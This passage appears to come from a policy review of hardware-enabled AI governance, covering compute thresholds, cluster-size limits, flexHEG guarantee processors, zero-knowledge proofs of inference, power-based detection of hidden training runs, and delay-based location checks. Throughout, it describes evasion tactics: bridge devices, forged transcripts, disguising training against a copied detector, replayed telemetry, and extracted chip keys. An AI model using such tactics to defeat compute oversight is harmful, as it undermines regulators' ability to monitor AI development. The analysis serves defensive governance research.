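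The second remedy is a delay. The auditor only has to confirm that it saw the hash some months earlier, and a public blockchain containing the hash would work as well. Petrie and Aarne imagine a system that halts each workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes a three-month delay on outside data. They calculate that a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, however, so the delays add up to 27 months, plus the time the runs take. With 29,000 chips, each run takes 100 days and the project takes about five years. With ten times as many chips, each run takes ten days and the total is about 30 months.

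A delay slows a patient developer but doesn't stop them. It also penalizes honest companies that want to train on last week's news or on conversations with their users. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of just a few seconds might be enough against clusters that secretly work on one model at the same time, because chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly.

So a regulator who wants an accurate count without a long wait needs some knowledge of what files contain. Somebody has to establish whether a file contains human writing, another model's output or a half-trained model. No counter can determine this, although it is a much narrower question than whether a program is safe.

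### Limits on cluster size

A regulator could avoid tracing data by limiting how many chips can work together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, an isolated group of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. In nine months, about the longest practical run, the group would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to set such a limit. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod whose members can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Under an adjustable cap, chips check each other's cryptographic IDs before communicating, and each may connect to only a limited number of others, which a regulator could raise or lower. Encrypting all traffic between chips would help enforce either limit, because a chip without the right key couldn't read the data.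 The adjustable cap is more practical in one respect, since failed chips are difficult to replace in a fixed set.

Both are vulnerable to bridges, which are compromised devices that carry data between pods. Separate pods can each train a copy of the model on different data and occasionally average their results. An attacker could use a few bridges to carry those averages, without touching the other chips. This would take far less work than defeating a meter on every chip.

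Better training methods may make bridges unnecessary. Ansari describes a proposal, prompted by a US government request for comment, to limit traffic outside an authorized pod to 1 gigabyte a second. Inside a pod, an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind that reached comparable model performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 40 times as many weights, so this doesn't prove that the leading companies could do the same, but the trend makes bandwidth caps less effective. It also makes delays of a few seconds less effective, because they matter little to chips that rarely exchange results. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude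 that regulators should use limits on cluster size only alongside something that tracks total computation.

### FLOP as a stand-in for capability

Even a perfect total would measure only the computation used, while regulators worry about what the finished model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at top speed. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

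A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. The largest training runs keep growing, and Grok 4's took about 50 times the EU's threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, so that it still covers only the most advanced models. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it came out at the end of 2024. If its 2,048 chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for 56 days, the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on whether the law is aimed at the leading models or at a particular level of danger.

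Developers can also gain capability in ways that a training threshold misses. Ansari lists four such loopholes, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. A company can fine-tune an existing model, so that the new training stays below the threshold. It can train a model below the threshold and then expand it. It can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Or it can let the finished model compute for longer before each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

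Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which computation belongs in that total. The model attempts many tasks, and training then adjusts its weights to favor what worked. Generating the attempts is inference, so an operator could hide much of the training computation by declaring it as ordinary customer traffic.

Petrie and Aarne's log would close some of these gaps. A model fine-tuned from weights with a certificate inherits their full count. Distillation is harder to count. Suppose a large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a small one takes 10²⁴ to train on its answers. If the answers enter as plain text from outside, the small model's count is 10²⁴. If they come with their log, the count is 1.01 × 10²⁶, and it would be just as high if the small model had trained on only one page of them, because the log records which computation could have influenced a model but not how much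 it did.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute an indirect but pragmatic measure of risk. It is objective, and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They would adjust the threshold whenever broad capability tests show that a model matches earlier performance with less computation. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

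This reply is convincing for harmless models above the line, whose developers face some paperwork and an evaluation. It is weaker for dangerous models below the line, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine them. It also doesn't justify a cap built into chips, which Al Ramiah and colleagues ultimately want, because a chip that halts at 10²⁶ FLOP stops harmless and dangerous models alike, without anyone evaluating them first.

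## Checking the content of a workload: flexible hardware-enabled guarantee designs

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) aim to let a chip treat harmless and dangerous workloads differently by examining what they do. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, originally imagined a chip that enforced agreed rules by itself, so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. One reason is that a chip can't detect its owner's intentions. If a company uses AI to search software for security holes, the computation may look the same whether the company wants to fix the holes or exploit them. Current designs check what the hardware can observe and leave the rest to inspectors and regulators.

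### Processor, interlock and enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer next to the AI chip. It monitors the chip's work, checks it against the rules, and signs a certificate with the result. Outsiders need to see only this certificate. The designers would publish the processor's full design so that rival governments could compare it with scans of randomly chosen units. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, in case one contains a hidden backdoor.

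The processor gets information about the workload from the interlock, which sits on the data path into and out of the AI chip. The interlock can record the pattern of data moving between chips. This pattern reveals more about the job than the computations on a single chip do, because a chip mostly multiplies matrices whether it is part of a large training run or answering customers' questions.

For a quick deployment, Petrie and Aarne favor building the interlock into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Companies other than Nvidia can make these cards, and Amazon already puts its own in servers with Nvidia chips. But a network card handles only traffic that leaves the server or rack, while the chips inside exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's much faster direct connection. To monitor the work done inside, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips'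 memory, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake the readings as they pass through other components.

The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A basic version uses seals and cameras to reveal tampering. A more ambitious version has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the enclosure then erases the chip's keys or destroys its circuits with a voltage surge.

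Heat makes it difficult to enclose an AI chip securely. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let air or liquid carry heat out without letting a probe in. IBM and the company Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest US government security rating, but these protect small cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state probably could. They can't estimate the cost per device.

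### Why the rules can change

AI methods change faster than chips do, so a rule fixed in silicon could become obsolete before the chip does. FlexHEG therefore keeps its rules in signed firmware, which the authorized parties can update. An owner might not install a stricter version. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require a new license every few months, and each license could specify a minimum firmware version.

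That is offline licensing, running on hardware intended for content checks. The same hardware could also keep the distributed FLOP count described earlier. For location checks, the chip could time an exchange with a trusted server and certify only that it is in a permitted area, without revealing where. FlexHEG could therefore support both content checks and the controls they are compared with. A flexHEG that only counts or checks licenses would be far easier to build, because the hard part is getting a small processor to establish what a workload does. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways the processor could try to do this.

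### Memory snapshots for auditors

The simplest way to check a workload's content is to record what the chips did and let auditors examine the record. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that firmware interrupt each chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip stores a hash of it, or sends the hash to a trusted server, so the developer can't later substitute a different copy. The interruptions have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one.

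The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. To test a transcript, an inspector picks a few pairs of consecutive copies and repeats only the training between them. Small variations in the hardware prevent an exact match, so the inspector checks that the result is close enough to the later copy. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used and what data went into it, and the inspector can also test the finished model.

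Inspectors are likely to find a very large run by examining a small share of a company's chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year, which is enough for about 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP at top speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that a chip in the secret run has saved at least one in the past 30 days. A chip picked at random from the whole fleet therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence of the run. The chance that 60 random inspections all miss is 0.962⁶⁰, or just under 10%. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates that a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would require about 24,300 inspections a year.

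The developer has to store a lot of data but doesn't necessarily have to hand it over. In Shavit's plan, both sides bring the transcript to a chip cluster they both trust, which has no outside connection, and the inspector learns only whether the checks passed. Petrie and Aarne describe a less private version in which engineers read the logs themselves. A company could also keep the logs sealed unless there is an incident.

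This method misses violations when a developer forges a convincing transcript. For example, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh random weights. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short number called a seed, which an inspector could use to regenerate them. Developers could also log a hash of their training data before the run, when they can't yet know which weights the chip will capture. It isn't obvious how to log the data in advance for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of it during training. Researchers have fooled earlier schemes for checking transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure one to future work.

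Another gap is that AI chips also run climate models and other programs that have no weights to capture. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these programs from training and would exempt some chips until somebody finds one, but those chips would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

### Automatic scanning

With automatic scanning, the guarantee processor tries to recognize a workload from its power use, memory use, network traffic and the number of chips involved. It could also examine the code sent to the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on the secure hardware could review the logs for signs that a workload has been disguised. Developers don't have to change their programs, and nothing sensitive leaves the machine.

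The processor looks for patterns that usually accompany a kind of workload, so it can miss prohibited workloads and flag permitted ones. A company whose permitted job triggers an alarm may not want to reveal the job to show that the alarm was false. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could instead write a small, harmless program that triggers the same false alarm.

Missed violations are the bigger problem, because someone with a copy of the scanning software can keep altering a forbidden program until it passes. The alterations may make the program slower, which is sometimes enough to deter people. Keeping the software secret would help too, but states are good at stealing secrets, and some agreements depend on every party being able to inspect the mechanism.

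Regulators could also keep old logs and scan them again whenever the software improves. A company that cheats secretly would then have to worry that a future version might catch it even if the current one doesn't, but this wouldn't deter a government that doesn't mind being exposed.

### Declared compute graphs

The guarantee processor would not have to infer what a workload is doing if developers declared it and the processor could verify their declarations. Developers declare each operation, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another or sending a block to a different chip. Linking every result to the data it came from produces a compute graph of the whole workload. Petrie and Aarne think ambitious research should concentrate on this method.

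In a static declaration, the developer submits the entire graph in advance. The guarantee processor can reject a forbidden workload before it starts, or allow the workload and confirm that the chip follows the graph. Of the flexHEG methods, this comes closest to a proof-gated workload. It suits programs with a fixed sequence of steps, but many language models don't have one. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each piece of text goes to a few specialized parts of the network, which are chosen based on the text.

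In a dynamic declaration, the software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor periodically checks the growing graph of operations. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the processor checks a record of what the program did rather than predicting what it will do. However, a forbidden workload could run for a while before a check catches it.

A developer could declare one operation and perform another, so the guarantee processor recomputes a random share of the results. Suppose the declared operation multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The result has about 16.8 million entries, and each takes 8,192 FLOP to calculate. The processor picks some entries at random, reads the row and column each depends on, and recalculates those entries, allowing for small rounding differences.

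If the chip performed some other calculation, almost every entry will be wrong, and a few checks will be enough to detect this. If a fraction *q* of the entries are wrong, the probability that *k* checks all miss them is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For example, if one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that 5,000 checks all miss the errors is less than 1%, and those checks would repeat only 0.03% of the multiplication. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to match the speed of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would let it recheck about half a percent of the chip's work.

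Recomputation tests only the operations that the developer declares. The declarations must also account for every change in the chip's memory, so if a block of data changes without a matching declaration, the change reveals undeclared work. This again depends on the guarantee processor getting accurate readings of the memory.

Recomputation gives statistical evidence, which can be strong but is not a deductive proof, and it covers only the operations in one run. Even if the graph is perfectly accurate, those operations may reveal little about whether the workload is dangerous. Training a model on poetry can involve exactly the same sequence of multiplications as training it on instructions for making nerve agents, with different numbers in the matrices. The graph can identify the input files, but someone still has to judge their contents. A chip also cannot easily detect whether it is training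 a complete model or one component of a larger system that the developer will assemble elsewhere.

Petrie and Aarne hope to use the graph to detect automatically whether a workload is training a model, whether it uses reinforcement learning, and whether the developer ran required tests properly. This would distinguish the two runs in the earlier example, in which only one developer carried out the safety tests, provided that someone had specified what counts as a real test.

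Developers would reveal the graph to the guarantee processor but not to outsiders. They would need software that makes the declarations, perhaps a modified version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. They might also have to give up some time-saving ways of overlapping operations if those made the checks unreliable.

The combined log would also grow too fast for every chip to keep a full copy for long. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip performs ten operations a second and that each operation takes a kilobyte to describe, so the log for 100,000 chips would grow by 1 gigabyte a second. The chips would have to divide up the analysis and pass on summaries.

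Ten operations a second also seems low. At that rate, a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would average 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per operation, enough to multiply two matrices of about 27,000 × 27,000. Many training operations are much smaller, so the real log could be many times larger.

### A restricted programming framework

The last method lets developers use the chip only through an approved set of commands, which leaves out commands that would make a forbidden workload possible. The framework can also require developers to state a model's size or number of layers before creating it, which makes those properties trivial to check. Necula and Lee's forward-only packet filters relied on a similar idea.

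Developers would have to disclose little, but they would need to rewrite any program that uses commands outside the framework. The framework blocks harmless programs that its designers didn't anticipate, though it doesn't raise false alarms the way a scanner does. Researchers who invent new training methods would probably have their programs blocked most often.

A framework can also let forbidden workloads through. Even if it has no command for training, it could still offer matrix multiplication, which a determined programmer can use to build training. Adapting existing tools such as PyTorch would save work, but Petrie and Aarne warn that code not designed to be secure may contain other ways around the restrictions.

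### Costs and timing

All four methods need trustworthy data, and data that travels between enclosures must be encrypted so the owner can't read or alter it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory, at 3 terabytes a second, would take about 11%.

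These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept cost increases of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, encrypting NVLink is plausible under regulation, while encrypting memory traffic would need strong political backing.

A larger enclosure would reduce the need for encryption. If it held a whole rack, the chips inside could exchange unencrypted data. But an attacker would then need to open only one enclosure to reach all of them, and technicians would have to open it to replace a failed chip.

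Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Building it into new AI chips would take much longer. They estimate one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced models. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. If they began at the end of 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

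Adding flexHEG to existing servers would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne outline an outside development program costing $10 million to $100 million, with separate projects for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the compute graph and the automatic checks. Their estimates for these projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years. If the parts proved easy to integrate with current hardware, deployment could follow within two to four years.

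### Prototypes and funding

The first known prototype dates from 2024, when *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues) described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. The builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. The power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 is useful for scanning but far from able to check a compute graph.

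Most of the early money came from a few philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, about two-thirds of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The grants include $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil, $1.2 million for Amodo Design, $461,000 for TamperSec, and about $1 million for universities. Longterm Wiki lists another $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for prototypes by Saturn Data.

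A larger round followed in 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for work that also included location checks, offline licensing, and attempts to break existing security features. Longview's announcement of the call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, raised the possibility of a new organization devoted to flexHEG that would aim to produce working devices in two to three years.

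These announcements show what the funders wanted to pay for, not what anyone has built with the money. Even if Longview awarded the full $10 million and all of it went to flexHEG, the total from these sources would be under $15 million, near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, calls for about $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype and test it in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product.

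FlexHEG had no complete working prototype at the time of Ansari's 2026 review, and the 2027 target now looks unachievable for hardware built into chips. An early version with seals, cameras and a modified network card might come sooner, but it would protect mainly against violators who fear being caught. Chip designers or data center operators would also have to agree to install it.

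## Experiments on verifying what AI workloads did

FlexHEG needs new hardware, but researchers have tested other ways to verify workloads on chips that companies already own. Some use cryptographic proofs, which are rigorous but slow. Others use power readings, which add little overhead but reveal only the broad type of work. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and several of the newest include an operator who tries to cheat.

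### Proving which model gave an answer

A company can publish a commitment, a short fingerprint of its model's weights. With each answer, it can then supply a proof that the answer came from those weights and the customer's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights from it.

The company builds the proof by rewriting the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks these sums in rounds. Each round, the company sends a short formula, the checker replies with a random number, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a company that cheated would almost certainly fail one. For steps that aren't sums, the company proves that every pair of input and output appears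 in an agreed table.

Checking a proof takes seconds, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use whole numbers 31 to 256 bits wide. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result.

Methods designed for language models have greatly reduced the time needed to produce a proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion weights. A specialized system from 2024, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) did the same for 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token, though on a newer chip. That proof took 41 to 50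 times as long as the calculation and cost about 6 cents.

The largest model whose inference has been proved so far has 401 billion weights, and each token uses about 16 billion of them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that produced the proof, in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves 111 tokens a second on one H100, in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Each batch therefore takes almost four minutes.

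By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the one token that follows a passage. It doesn't check the random choice models often make between likely tokens, and it still passes if a company cuts an answer short. Sable's proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the stopping point. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the two versions had the same first choice for the next token at 86% of positions. If a company proved answers from the whole-number version but served the original, the proofs would not cover the model its customers used.

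A company could withhold each answer until its proof is ready, so a proof can control what leaves the data center. But the chip has to do the calculation before anyone can prove it, so a proof-based gate can't prevent a forbidden workload from running.

Anthropic suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, an operator might prove that its chips were serving customers and not training a new model. But with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, the operator would need roughly that many proving chips for every chip that serves customers, so it could realistically prove only a random sample of the work. A valid proof would show that a particular model gave an answer, but it would not show that the answer or the model is safe.

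### Proofs of training and of training data

Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof has to cover the model's predictions, the calculation of each weight's adjustment and the adjustment itself, at every step. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image classifier with only 10 million weights. They consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques.

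Researchers have got further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. *VeriLoRA* (2025) sets out a protocol for proving each fine-tuning step. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step took two to four minutes on models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-weight model, proving one step used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fit on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processed the model one layer at a time.

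*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to the training data. The developer commits to a data set in advance, and the proof shows that each step used data from it. In the one of two settings that needed less computation, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof for the whole run took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

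If the proofs form an unbroken chain from known starting weights to the finished model, they also rule out secret training on other data in between, which an inspector couldn't do from a list of files alone. But as with a compute graph, somebody still has to judge what the files contain.

Liang and colleagues' method tests the finished model rather than proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those passages. For a 13-billion-weight model, they estimate that a proof for a 512-token passage would take 131 seconds. They got this figure by timing the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the times.

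The auditor can choose what to measure. A safety test could measure how much probability the model assigns to refusing a dangerous request. A proof of that result is closer to a safety claim than a proof that some calculation took place, and a regulator could withhold the next license until it receives the proof. But a model can pass on the chosen passages and still give harmful answers to other prompts. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

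### Repeating the work

An auditor with access to the model can repeat part of the work and compare the results. Small rounding differences complicate the comparison, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. For example, if a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

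Real chips keep more digits, but they add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they process together. A tiny difference can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on that one. Two honest runs of the same model can therefore produce different answers to the same prompt.

Auditors can allow for this by comparing the model's intermediate results and accepting small differences. *TOPLOC* compresses some of those results into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. In tests on several types of GPU, it detected every change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. Checking is much faster than the original inference because the auditor already has the full answer and can process all its tokens at once.

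Other methods combine sampling with cryptography. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. For a 7-billion-weight model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The method is less secure, however, because a company that altered only a small part of the calculation could escape any given check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead produces full cryptographic proofs for a sample of the model's layers, and extends this to a 70-billion-weight model, though in only one run.

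There is less evidence about repeating training. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 method that controls rounding precisely enough for an auditor to replay a training run and get matching results. But the auditor needs access to the weights and data, and a full replay takes as much computing power as the original run. Treaty partners would also need computers that both sides trust, as in Shavit's plan, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

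Repetition can verify work only after the chips have done it, because the auditor needs the original results for comparison. For inference, the delay could be seconds. For training, an auditor could check early parts of a run while later parts continue.

### Confidential computing

Of the methods tested here or already on sale, only attestation can check a program before it starts. Nvidia's recent data center GPUs have a "confidential computing" mode, which runs the chip's work in a trusted execution environment. Whoever holds the model or data can withhold the decryption keys until the chip has attested to the right software. For example, two governments could agree on a piece of testing software and let only that software decrypt the model.

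Like any attestation, this verifies only which software is running, and only if the chip's key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Confidential computing is faster than generating proofs because the chip does its arithmetic as usual. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that enters or leaves the protected area. In a large training run, this would mainly be the constant traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, but this is a rough calculation and not a benchmark result.

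### Telling training from inference

Checking some rules requires only a broad classification of the workload, such as whether a data center licensed to serve customers is secretly training a model. Since Ansari's review in April 2026, three groups have tested whether such classification works on disguised workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to recognize AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic to the rest of the server. They collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The software was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads as training. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips.

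The researchers then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the detector. To disguise the training, they mixed it with inference, imitated cryptocurrency mining, and spread the work across as many as eight chips. Using several chips didn't help much, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognizable patterns. The detector caught at least 99.6% of the multi-chip runs.

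In the last round, the evader had a copy of the detector. One trick was to run the copy alongside the workload and train only while the copy rated training as unlikely. These tricks hid up to 94% of the training from the previous version of the detector. After the researchers retrained the detector on similar tricks, it caught 43% to 87% of runs that used a trick it hadn't been trained on.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could replay old readings from a permitted job, so Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need tamper-resistant counters and signed reports.

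A sensor owned by the inspector avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. Five seconds of data were enough to sort workloads into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models new to the detector. Training is recognizable because the chip briefly draws less power while it updates the weights.

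The experiments tested four ways of disguising training on 17 models. The hardest to detect was LoRA fine-tuning diluted with inference, which the improved detector caught 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model, so an eight-week run would take 11 to 26 weeks. But the tests used one chip on a laboratory bench, which is very different from a data center, and putting a probe on every chip would require a lot of access.

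Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect AI training. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

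A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. To avoid this, the researchers combined the evidence from a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for that day. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was very effective. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs within a day. In an experiment with a small model, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

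The results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center and built their own model of what inference looks like. They also left out an obvious countermeasure, a battery large enough to smooth the rhythm. An inspector could respond by placing a second meter between the battery and the chips.

Classification is the only one of these methods that can recognize an undeclared training run while it is happening. It gives a verdict every few seconds or minutes, so it could trigger a cutoff, but each false alarm would interrupt a paying customer's work. Classification reveals very little about a workload's content. The meter detects a repeating schedule, which some non-AI programs share. If a site has permission for small training runs, the power signal alone doesn't show whether a given run is one of those or part of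 a much larger one.

### One run, checked four ways

The earlier example, a run on 16,000 H100s for eight weeks, uses 896,000 chip-days of computing. The table compares the extra computing each kind of check would need.

| Check | Extra chip-days | Basis | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Close to 0 | Existing counters | During the run |
| Attestation | About 27,000 | 3% for encrypting traffic between chips | Before the run |
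| Repeating a 1% sample | About 9,000 | 100 of 10,000 segments | After each segment |
| Proving every step | About 900 million | 1,000 times the original computation | After each step |

The auditor divides the run into 10,000 segments of about eight minutes and repeats a random sample of 100. The chance of missing every falsified segment is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, if the developer falsified 5% of the segments, and 37% if the developer falsified only 1%. The developer would have to save the weights at the start of every segment, which would take 8 petabytes for a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each. The auditor would need a similar cluster, since a different arrangement of chips changes the rounding.

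Proving every step would take all 16,000 chips about 153 years. This estimate is optimistic because its overhead factor of 1,000 comes from LoRA fine-tuning of much smaller models. If the overhead of training proofs fell to the 41 to 50 times that Solberg achieved for inference, the same chips would still need six to eight years.

Proving only the finished model's test results would take far less computation. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds per passage for a 13-billion-weight model, so proving the results of a 1,000-passage test would take a single chip about 36 hours. A model with 400 billion weights would take longer, but the time would not depend on how long the developer had trained it.

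## Location checks: cost simulations, deployed tools and legislation

A location check requires far less work from a chip than a proof about its program, because the chip only has to sign a random number and send it back. Nvidia has a location tool that covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Congress is considering a bill that could require location checks on exported chips.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

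A round trip of 1 millisecond at the speed of light means the chip is at most 150 kilometers from the server. Light moves about a third more slowly through ordinary glass fiber, which would lower the limit to about 100 kilometers.

Researchers call the trusted server a landmark server, and the regulator has to know its position. The number the server sends has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the owner could have the chip sign replies in advance and store them on a computer near the server. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. Each server's fastest reply gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be inside all the circles.

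Suppose a company has approval to install chips in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away. A round trip through a straight fiber would take 3 milliseconds. Real cables bend and routers cause delays, so say the fastest reply takes 8 milliseconds. Multiplying by 150 kilometers per millisecond gives a limit of 1,200 kilometers. The nearest point of mainland China, including Hainan, is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. It could still be in Indonesia or southern Vietnam. If smugglers moved it to Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, no reply could arrive in less than 17 milliseconds, and the check would no longer rule out China.

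An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but making it seem nearer would require a signal faster than light. A relay next to the server doesn't help, because it has to forward the random number to the chip and wait for the signature. However, someone who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto a laptop in Singapore, and the laptop will pass every check while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

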